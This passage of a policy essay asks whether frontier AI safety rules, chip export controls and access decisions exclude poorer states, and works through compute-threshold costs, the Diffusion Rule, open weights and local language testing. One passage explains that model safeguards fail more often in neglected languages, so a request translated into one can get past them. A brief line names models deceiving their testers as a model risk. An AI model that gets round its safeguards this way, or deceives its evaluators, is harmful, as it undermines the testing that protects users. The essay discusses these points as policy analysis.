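Support among poorer states was broader at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, where ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed that frontier AI could pose severe risks. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists nine poorer states among the signatories: India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye and Ukraine. Of these, only Kenya and Türkiye also signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal at its launch. The comparison is loose, because the Seoul ministers were already working together at a summit and the 2026 appeal is still open. But the appeal also calls for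 mandatory testing and a new international institution, which is a bigger request than agreeing that a danger exists, and some governments may believe in the danger but distrust these remedies.

A further declaration was signed in Paris on 9 November, but no poorer state signed it that day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and ten companies. The signatories promised common evaluation methods and a public store of results, which any government could use. They also promised to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", but did not settle whose recognition should count in other countries.

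Britain has a plan of its own. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI during the country's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), set out four guardrails for it:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
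- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

No state has signed the Compact because there is no agreed text yet. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

Roughly eight of the G20's nineteen member countries are middle-income, including Brazil, India and Indonesia, and the African Union is also a member. If the whole group accepted a Compact, poorer states would therefore make up a larger share of its supporters than they did of the September appeal's at launch. Agreement will be difficult because the G20 works by consensus. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, told the General Assembly that his country was committed not to "regulate preemptively", and India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape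 its ecosystem", as Jahangir and Hendrix record. The American government's hostility to global governance of AI may be a larger obstacle than either country's position.

### What it costs to cross a threshold

The claim that frontier standards bind only a handful of companies can be checked with some arithmetic. A chip rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second does less than that in practice, partly because it spends time waiting for data. Suppose it performs 7 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. To reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer then needs

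10²⁵ ÷ (7 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁰ seconds of chip time,

or about 4 million chip-hours. The 10²⁶ threshold in California, New York and South Korea takes ten times as many. Rents depend on the chip, the contract and the state of the market, so the table uses two round figures. A developer paying $8 an hour would pay twice the higher amount.

| Threshold | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $4 an hour | Time on 10,000 chips |
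|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 million | $8 million | $16 million | 17 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 40 million | $79 million | $159 million | 165 days |

These sums cover only the computation for training. Staff, data and failed experiments can easily cost more. Even so, the EU's threshold is lower than its reputation suggests. At the lower rental price, a developer could reach it for less than the average budget of a new AI safety institute.

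So far few countries have developers above either the 10²⁵ or the 10²⁶ line. Most companies don't publish their training compute, so any list depends on estimates. The United States has several developers above 10²⁵ and some above 10²⁶. China has developers above 10²⁵, but its position at 10²⁶ is less certain. France and Canada are not on the list under Schwab and colleagues' estimates, though France could join at any time because Mistral could afford a run of that size. China was itself a middle-income country in the World Bank's 2025 classification, so it is already a very large exception to the claim that thresholds spare poorer states. No developer in Africa, Latin America or South Asia is publicly known to have crossed either line.

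The EU's lighter duties are modest, but they also apply to developers of much smaller models, so they do not fall only on a handful of rich companies. In guidelines from 2025, the European Commission treats 10²³ FLOP as a rough sign that a model counts as general-purpose. Training at that scale takes about 40,000 chip-hours and costs $80,000 to $160,000, which a start-up in Nairobi or Karachi could raise. If the start-up put its model on the European market, it would have to provide documentation and meet the other lighter duties. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation.

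### What happens as computation gets cheaper

If the price of computation halved three times, a training run at the EU's threshold would cost $1 million to $2 million, and 10²⁶ FLOP would cost roughly what 10²⁵ costs now. Universities and mid-sized firms in middle-income countries could then cross the EU's threshold.

Defenders can answer that the Commission could raise the threshold, but this would weaken their argument that the standards protect people. Developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computation, so a model below a raised threshold may be as dangerous as an earlier model above the old one. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶ to spare an Indian laboratory, it would also stop automatically covering American and Chinese models just below that figure, including ones that criminals could use against India.

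A relative threshold might do better. Regulators could, for example, cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used in the largest known training run. Latecomers would stay below it without anyone having to amend the law. But a developer might not know before training whether the rules would apply. The Commission could instead raise the fixed threshold and use its existing power to designate dangerous models below it one by one. Critics who worry about gatekeeping would have reason to dislike that, because it replaces a number that anyone can check with the Commission's judgment.

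Small-firm exemptions have a similar weakness. California applies its heavier duties only to companies above a revenue threshold, which would exempt almost any newcomer from a poorer state. But revenue measures a company's ability to pay, and a well-funded laboratory with no sales could build a dangerous model. A sensible compromise would keep safety testing for every developer above the compute threshold but reduce the paperwork and fines for small ones. A public institute could perhaps do the testing for free.

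Most developers in poorer states will adapt someone else's model instead of training their own. The possibility that they could acquire duties that way is a weak objection to the defenders' view under present rules. Under the same Commission guidelines, a developer generally takes on a model provider's duties when its modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, a third is about 1.3 million chip-hours. A team in Accra that fine-tuned the model on 64 chips for a week would use about 11,000 chip-hours, or 0.3% of the original total. It would take on no duties as a model provider, though the EU's rules for particular uses of AI might still apply to its product. A developer that crossed the threshold would answer only for its modification.

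Compliance costs can also reach poorer states through higher prices. If testing and reporting cost a developer $50 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue could recover the money by charging 0.5% more, while one with $500 million in revenue would have to charge 10% more. The large companies that serve most users could therefore comply without raising prices much, but smaller rivals, whose cheaper products may suit poorer customers, would find that harder.

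Foreign standards give a company little reason to leave a small market, because a developer that has tested a model for Europe can sell the same model in Rwanda without repeating the tests. But if Rwanda wrote its own standard, and meeting it cost $1 million a year while the developer earned $300,000 there, the developer would probably leave unless Rwanda waived the rule. Small states can get the protection of large markets' standards fairly cheaply, but they may lose access to models if they insist on different ones.

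## The view that chips, money and access decisions exclude poorer states, not safety standards

Rwanda could drop every safety rule it has and still lack the computers to train a frontier model. Some people conclude that the debate over safety standards focuses on the wrong barrier. They argue that poorer states were already excluded before any legislature set a compute threshold, because the chips are elsewhere, the American government decides who may buy more of them, and a few companies decide who may use the strongest models.

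Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, expressed a version of this view at a conference in Shanghai in July. "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning," he said, arguing that countries first had to be able to seize technological opportunities and join the global AI economy (Chen 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). If he is right, it would make little difference to poorer states whether safety standards are fair.

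### Where the computing power is

Companies package nearly every advanced AI chip in Taiwan, so customs records roughly show where the chips go next. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on those records, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share is growing and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), a Taiwanese news story on the same data. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are less powerful, partly because of export controls.

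Everyone else, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, shares the remaining 18% or so of computing power. *How to bridge the global AI divide* (Signé, 2026) puts Africa and Latin America together at 3%, though more than a quarter of the world's people live there.

The distribution looks less unequal when countries are grouped by income. Middle- and low-income countries hold 23% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). But that group includes China, and most of the world's data centres do not train AI models. Africa hosts less than 1% of all data centres, according to UNICEF's *Data infrastructure in the AI era*.

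Hosting a data centre also differs from controlling it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) maps the supply chain positions that countries hold through their own companies and those they only host. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four, including chip assembly and testing. Swiss companies hold nine, while Switzerland hosts one. Liu and Turobov caution that neither company ownership nor hosting gives a government control by itself, but a state that only hosts has fewer ways to influence who gets the computing time.

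Catching up would be expensive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's stock of AI computing power at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, growing 3.3-fold a year. A country that wanted 1% of that stock would need 171,000 H100s. Renting them at $2 an hour, the lower of the two prices used earlier, would cost about $3 billion a year. If the global stock kept growing at the same rate, those chips would make up only 0.3% of it a year later. *Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets*, from IFC, the World Bank's private-sector arm, found that costs rise faster with added capacity in upper-middle-income countries than in high-income ones, possibly because high-income countries have better access to technology and larger economies of scale.

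Maps of data centres overstate the exclusion of poorer states in one respect. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of where the largest machines are, notes that many of them are open to remote customers, so their location does not show who uses them. A start-up in Accra, for example, can rent chips in Virginia if it has the money.

Many people in poorer countries do not use the AI that companies already offer them. In May 2025 internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Because 93% of people in high-income countries are online, against 27% in low-income ones, the gap per person was roughly 170-fold. These figures cover only ChatGPT, so they miss people who use a rival service or run a model themselves. Even so, it's hard to blame a gap of that size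 on frontier safety standards, since none of them restricted ChatGPT in low-income countries.

### How the Diffusion Rule sorted countries

Differences in wealth explain much of this distribution, but in January 2025 the American government tried to set part of it by law. A week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to anywhere in the world, but relaxed that requirement more for some countries than for others. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes the rule in detail, and Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) gives the approximate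 number of countries with caps.

| Group | Countries | Advanced chips | Unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18, including Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Effectively no limit | Exempt from the licence requirement for most users |
| Capped countries | About 120, including India, Mexico and Switzerland | Small orders free; larger ones under caps | Licence, with a presumption of refusal |
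| States under an American arms embargo | China, Iran, North Korea and others | Tight existing restrictions | Licence, with a presumption of refusal |

A buyer in a capped country such as Kenya would have had these options:

1. It could import about 1,700 advanced chips a year without an individual licence.
2. If it wanted more, it could apply to become a "national" validated end user. A company that met BIS's security standards could then buy up to 320,000 advanced chips by the end of 2027. BIS set the allowance about one generation behind what it thought the most advanced models would need.
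3. Otherwise it needed an ordinary licence, with a contract or purchase order for the exact amount.

Companies based in the United States or an allied country could instead seek "universal" approval, which let them build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed states. They had to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and put less than 7% in any one capped country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank.

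The caps were generous by the standards of most poorer states. Assuming, as earlier, 7 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a laboratory with 1,700 chips could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 97 days. At $2 an hour per chip, renting 1,700 chips would cost about $30 million a year, and renting 320,000 would cost $5.6 billion. Nearly every laboratory in Africa would have run out of money long before reaching the caps, so the caps would have mattered more to big Indian companies and to rich countries such as Switzerland.

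Income did not decide which countries had caps, as the Swiss case shows, and only ten of the EU's 27 members were on the list of allies. But every country on the list was rich. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) called the result a "two-tiered world order" but considered the rule very unlikely to work. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, compared the groups to first class, coach and no ticket. The Carnegie Endowment was calmer, noting that most of the world's AI computing power was already concentrated before the rule.

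### Security as a condition of access

The Diffusion Rule complicates the view that chips exclude poorer states and safety standards don't, because it used safety standards to ration chips. BIS justified the controls by warning that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance, dangers that also appear in safety law. It said the same models could bring large benefits if approved organisations used them under secure conditions.

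That reasoning could have led to a test under which any company with a secure enough data centre could buy as many chips as it liked. Instead, BIS grouped companies by where they were headquartered and used security to judge them only within each group. A Kenyan company with the most secure data centre in the world could have won the national allowance, but never universal approval.

BIS also judged governments. It justified the exemption that let companies send model weights to allied countries by saying that those governments had acted to prevent diversion (the resale or transfer of technology to forbidden users) and that their economies encouraged firms to use AI. The Diffusion Rule therefore came closer than any frontier safety law to separating insiders from outsiders in the way critics of safety standards predict.

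Safety was only one purpose of the BIS export restrictions. BIS also cited a 2018 law that directs it to maintain American leadership in technology, which is a reason to limit India's computing power even if its data centres are perfectly secure. A government left off the list could not tell how much of the decision was due to its own weak controls, which it could fix, and how much was due to American commercial strategy.

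On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying with the caps, the Trump administration said that it would not enforce the rule. Commerce officials said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with other countries, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Crouse (2025) noted in *Trump Rescinds Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, Huawei Chip Exports Crackdown Remains* that the change freed India, Mexico and Switzerland from limits on what they could buy.

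A year later the American share of new computing power had gone up. This is decent evidence that money and demand kept chips out of poorer states more than the caps did. The caps could still have done harm, since they were meant to bind several years later, when capped countries might have wanted far more chips.

### The chip rules of late 2026

The rules that replaced the Diffusion Rule single out fewer countries. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed licences to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). The same regulation restored older licence requirements for countries the United States treats as security concerns and deleted most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

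Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had determined that the five countries presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). There is some evidence for this. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the AI computing power there. But mismatched trade records can have innocent causes, and Malaysia is only one of the five countries.

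Four of the five are middle-income countries, and the rule requires a licence rather than banning exports. But under an exemption, an American company can send chips to its own data centre in Jakarta without a licence if the exporter reports the shipment, while an Indonesian company ordering the same chips for the building next door needs one. The Indonesian company cannot qualify for the exemption by guarding its chips better.

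The rule also narrows the remote access that lets companies in poorer states get around a shortage of local chips. Since 2009 BIS had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or a state under an American arms embargo. That amount is about 760 advanced chips by the White House's earlier conversion.

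BIS (2026) says the limit's purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls on physical chips. China is the main target, but the embargo list has more than 20 countries, including Libya and Sudan. The limit seems to apply to a data centre's customers from all these countries combined, so an operator with one large Chinese client might turn away a small Sudanese one that posed no danger.

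Officials judge countries partly because they cannot track individual chips. Export controls rely on governments being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and detect whether it has been moved through a third country, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, concludes that the controls provide neither ability. Better hardware could eventually let an honest buyer in Jakarta prove how it was using its chips. Ansari cites estimates that the most useful mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. The paper also describes a proposal by researcher Haydn Belfield for a chip agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

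China may also restrict access to its AI. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers installing a restricted model abroad, but not using one through a website, app or API. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A ministry in Addis Ababa that wanted to run a restricted Chinese model on its own servers, to keep citizens' records in the country, might then need Chinese permission for the model and, depending on the supplier, an American export licence for the chips.

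### Who gets the strongest models first

The June restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 showed that access to finished models can depend on the US government. Under the American review, the government may use a strong model first and trusted partners second, and an American bank or power company will qualify as a partner more easily than a Kenyan one.

The June restrictions also hurt rich countries. A hospital in Lyon that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access to it, as would one in Kinshasa. In the short run, the restrictions separated the United States from all other countries, and poorer states suffered mainly because they had fewer alternatives.

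Poorer states can also be the last to learn about a danger. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the American government first, and they did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the Americans, had confirmed that the discovery concerned algorithms now in use.

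The news went from two companies to Washington, then to at least one close ally, and then to the public. If Kenya's central bank had no such briefing, it would have learned of the weakness at the same time as the public, including criminals.

There were good reasons for this secrecy, since publishing the methods could have helped attackers target banks everywhere. Institutions that upgrade slowly, many of them in poorer states, would probably have suffered most. The companies also said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which any country can adopt. The bank in Nairobi therefore knows that the remedy is to adopt those standards. But it does not know which algorithm is weak, so it cannot tell which systems to replace first, and the order matters because its technical staff is small.

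There is no agreed list of which governments to tell about a discovery like this, or when. People who see access decisions as the real barrier can reasonably say that a seat on a committee on evaluation methods would not have led anyone to notify Kenya. Kenya signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal for shared reports of serious incidents, which would come closer to ensuring such notice, though a laboratory finding might not count as an incident.

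### Open-weight models as a way around the barriers

Poorer states can get strong AI while avoiding most of these barriers by using open-weight models. Once a developer in Kampala has downloaded one, no foreign company or government can switch it off. Some of these models also need little hardware. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, gets results comparable to Grok 4, a closed model from 2025, on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Compressed to four bits per parameter, OLMo needs 16 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics card, while Grok 4 would need more than 1,000 gigabytes.

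Grok 4 is no longer at the frontier, and a model that matches it on several benchmarks may still be worse at other tasks. The best open-weight models in December 2026 are much larger than OLMo, mostly Chinese, and some months behind the strongest models that companies sell. The leading American laboratories also have even stronger models that they have not released. A lag of months hardly matters to a clinic that wants patient leaflets in Luganda, but it matters more to a bank whose attackers have found a way to use the newest closed models.

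Neither American law nor the Diffusion Rule has prevented developers from publishing weights. According to the Carnegie Endowment, BIS tied its control on closed models to open ones, so that the threshold rose automatically as open-weight models improved. Restricting a model weaker than one anybody could download would have achieved little. EU rules come closer to limiting open release, because a developer whose model falls in the stricter tier has to assess and reduce its risks even if it publishes the weights.

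The safety argument for going further is that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. A company that discovers its hosted model is helping someone make a pathogen can close the account and repair the model. If it has published the weights, it can do neither, and users can remove its safeguards. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how such capabilities spread. In this model, once one developer has shown that something is possible, the cost of reproducing it falls as hardware and methods improve. More people then find the capability worth acquiring, which widens the gap between the number who want it and the number a safety regime would permit to have it.

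In that framework, publishing a model's weights immediately cuts the cost to little more than the price of running the model. Withholding them would delay the spread without stopping it. The delay is still useful if hospitals, software companies and governments use it to prepare, but how much they gain depends on who gets early access to the closed model. If only American and European institutions get it, poorer states would give up the free model and receive little of the extra protection.

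A limit on open weights would also have to bind Chinese developers to achieve much. If only the United States and the EU restricted them, people in Kampala could still download Chinese models, and so could criminals. In its draft controls, Beijing exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. This would keep Chinese models available for now, but China could restrict them later, possibly for reasons unrelated to safety.

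A safety standard that restricts open weights could exclude poorer states in a way that chips and money have not. Some limits may still benefit them. Costa Rica, for example, might well want developers to withhold a model that would let any gang repeat the ransomware attack of 2022. A narrow rule could stop publication only when a model failed a published test for a severe danger, and only for a fixed period. During that period, developers could offer public institutions in poorer states hosted access to the model at a low price. But hosted access can end overnight, as it did for users of Fable 5 in June. A government that cannot run the test itself would also have to trust American, British or Chinese evaluators to judge which models are too dangerous for its citizens to download.

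## The view that poorer states should define and test safety themselves

A government that wants to test AI models itself first has to decide what to test them for. Some critics think poorer states lose most at this stage, because others have already settled what counts as a safety problem. Liz Orembo, who works for the think tank Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, makes this argument in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). She complains that the safety session at the UN's Geneva dialogue in July was about making national frameworks compatible, as if countries already agreed on what safety is.

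Orembo separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do wherever it runs, such as deceiving its testers or helping someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks come from how a system interacts with a particular society and its institutions. Her examples include a credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers, an automated welfare system with no way to appeal, and a medical translator that fails in a language nobody tested. She considers worries about model risks legitimate but objects to safety institutes centring their work on them.

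| | Test for model risks | Test for deployment risks |
|---|---|---|
| Typical question | Can this model help someone break into a bank? | Does the clinic's app give patients the right instructions? |
| What testers need | Early access to the model, often with its safeguards off | The finished product, and people who speak the language and know the job |
| Where the result holds | Wherever the same model runs | Mostly in places like the one tested |
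| Who can act on it | The developer, or a regulator able to stop the release | The hospital, ministry or company using the product |

Deployment tests are practical for poorer states because they don't require early access to frontier models. Safety institutes get that access through voluntary deals with developers, and a new institute in Kampala would struggle to get the same terms. But to test whether a translation app works in Luganda, it would need only the app and some nurses who speak Luganda.

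### Passing every test and failing in the clinic

Suppose a safety institute checks a new model for help with pathogens, cyberattacks and deception, and finds nothing alarming. A firm in Lilongwe then builds the released model into an app that takes notes for midwives, and a woman says that her waters have broken. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation saying that in some local languages the phrase translates literally as "thrown away water". An app that took the words literally would record spilled water and raise no alarm. The institute's evaluations may have been sound, but none included that phrase or a clinic with no doctor to notice the mistake.

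Orembo adds that the usual tools of safety regulation depend on a country's institutions. A transparency report, for example, is useful only if journalists read it, a data protection authority can act on it and courts will hear complaints.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes medical errors in machine translation to and from Tigrinya, a language spoken by between 7 and 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Translations have turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes, and patients have been told that they had received intravenous insecticides when the original said antibiotics. The panel concludes that AI is not ready for high-stakes use unless it has been adapted, constrained and tested for the language and culture concerned.

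These examples show how bad the errors can be, but not how common they are. They also don't fit well in a complaint about frontier standards, because a translation program can be far too small for any compute threshold to cover. A defender of the EU's rules could reasonably say that nobody wrote them to regulate translation programs. Orembo would presumably reply that this is her point, since governments have put their money and best testers into frontier models and nobody has done the same for translation programs.

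Some of the panel's other findings do concern large models. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and optimise current models for only a small fraction of them. More than 1,000 languages already have the social and digital foundations for inclusion. Recent studies suggest that the performance gap between dominant and neglected languages is not narrowing. Models also produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English.

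That last finding blurs Orembo's distinction, because a safeguard that works in English but fails in Tigrinya is a weakness in the model itself. A criminal in Paris could translate a request into a neglected language, then translate the answer back. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to want safety tests in African languages and to pay for some of them.

Some evidence suggests that local design helps. The panel cites an AI assistant in one national health app that got 93% of first-line triage decisions right, against 85% for a comparable foreign product. This is a single comparison, so the result may not hold elsewhere. The panel also credits an Indian programme that screened over 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, but attributes its success partly to an existing care network that made sure patients got treatment. The panel therefore says evaluators should test the whole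 deployed system, "including model, tools, environment and users".

### How much testing would be enough

Abhishek Singh of India's AI mission said at the New Delhi summit that developers mostly evaluate models in English, although India has 22 official languages. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how anyone could sustain careful, community-led testing across thousands of languages.

Rough arithmetic suggests that the work is large but manageable. If nurses check 200 translated instructions in one language and find no dangerous mistakes, a standard statistical rule lets them be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5%, provided the sample resembles real use. A hospital that translated 100 instructions a day might still see one or two dangerous mistakes daily. To lower the upper limit to 0.1%, the nurses would have to check 3,000 instructions and find no dangerous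 mistakes.

At five minutes each, that would take 250 hours for one language. Masakhane, an African language research group, works on 50 of the continent's more than 2,000 languages. Covering those 50 would take 12,500 hours, or about six years of one person's full-time work. An institute with $10 million a year, the average budget of the new safety institutes, could afford that.

Repeating the tests is harder, because developers update their models often and a result for one version gives little information about the next. Testers also need realistic phrases to check, and would have to write separate sets for clinics, courts and farms.

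### What poorer states have built so far

Sharma and Munga (2026) observe in *South-South AI Collaboration* that governments from Nairobi to Jakarta increasingly see AI as a practical tool for development and public services. A health ministry with this view has more use for a test of a medical app than for a test about biological weapons.

Most of the new testing work comes from outside government. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a group of research and civil-society organisations, launched at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026. Its founders include a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, India's Digital Futures Lab and Brazil's ITS Rio. Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, said that many countries in the Global South were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and that groups working close to users could find harms that laboratory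 tests miss.

The network plans five projects for its first year: multilingual benchmarks, a classification of gender-related harms, guidelines for public procurement, better evaluation methods, and tests of health information systems. Chenai Chair of Masakhane said that a farming tool that speaks in a man's voice could increase violence against women in places with high gender inequality, the kind of problem the second project might identify.

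Procurement may be the most important way for poorer states to enforce their own safety tests. A ministry of health can refuse to buy a tool that fails a test in Hausa, even if EU or US regulators don't recognise the result. This largely resolves the worry that foreign regulators would ignore such tests for products that governments buy, but it does little about chatbots that patients use on their own phones.

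The day before the launch, AI companies announced the New Delhi Frontier AI commitments, promising to share data on how people use their models and to develop benchmarks for performance in many languages. The usage data could help testers choose phrases that people really type. But the commitments are only promises, and Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant told the meeting that "there is no penalty of not being safe". The United Nations panel also notes that companies have no common standard for analysing usage without invading people's privacy.

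Kenya has gone further than most African governments. It belongs to the network of AI safety institutes, and its Communications Authority runs a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out new AI applications under its supervision. Orembo calls these steps encouraging but says Kenya still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems and contribute its own benchmarks.

She doubts that each of Africa's 54 countries could build a sophisticated institute, so she proposes one that works through the African Union. A shared institute would also make developers less likely to abandon small markets such as Rwanda's over the cost of a separate test. If 20 countries, each worth $300,000 a year to a developer, accepted one test costing $1 million a year, the developer would earn $6 million a year there and have good reason to stay. Getting the 20 governments to accept results from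 testers none of them controlled may be harder than arranging the money.

Southeast Asia is already trying a regional approach. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Malaysia established an AI safety network for ASEAN, the region's association of states, during its 2025 chairmanship. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said such bodies had to outlast the governments that created them, and warned about standards "strong on paper" that nobody can enforce.

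### India, Nigeria and the right to decide

Orembo wants African evidence to change what international tests cover. Some governments want to decide for themselves what their tests should cover, regardless of the international ones.

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, has defended each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem. That right is broader than a seat on a drafting committee, and would naturally include building national models and judging them by national rules. India cannot yet make full use of it because, as the analysts Kapoor and Saad point out, the country has still to develop sovereign AI capabilities, though it is wary of depending on foreign technology. A national model would also need testing as much as a foreign one, since an Indian developer can neglect a language such as Santali as easily as a Californian one can.

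Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, in effect rejected any approach to AI that starts from danger when he spoke of paranoia in a speech at the UN. But Nigeria's own AI strategy pays close attention to safety, so he may have been rejecting other people's fears more than safety itself. A Nigerian test for fraud over mobile phones would be consistent with his speech.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

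China has offered poorer states a new international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO is based in Shanghai and sits outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes, though the UN secretary-general attended the signing.

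The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African states among the original signatories. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The table shows some of the first group and all eight of the second.

| Region | Signed on 16 July (selection) | Signed on 30–31 July |
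|---|---|---|
| Africa | Cameroon, Ethiopia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

By November, the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. China's legislature had ratified the agreement, and a ministry spokesman said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and building capacity in the Global South (Mchunu, 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*).

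The ministry's account of the agreement omits the voting rules, which will matter more than the number of members. If each member has one vote, a coalition of small states could outvote China on a standard. If members decide by consensus, Togo could, at least in principle, block a text that China wanted, and China could block any text. If votes are weighted by financial contributions, the host will probably dominate.

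*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a body of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists "harmonizing technical standards" among WAICO's main functions. This means agreeing on common specifications. Neither account mentions a power to certify a model or keep one off a market, so a developer in Addis Ababa would not gain the right to sell anywhere just because its government had joined. Common specifications can still become a condition of trade if members write them into their own laws.

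### Do rival bodies weaken the gate or divide states into blocs?

Emrys Schoemaker's essay *The Politics of Inevitability* (The Global, 2026) lists four models of governance available to states in July 2026. Two were the UN's dialogue and WAICO. The third was a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry-funded American standards body that would vet frontier models. The fourth was Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on chips and minerals whose members must be politically aligned.

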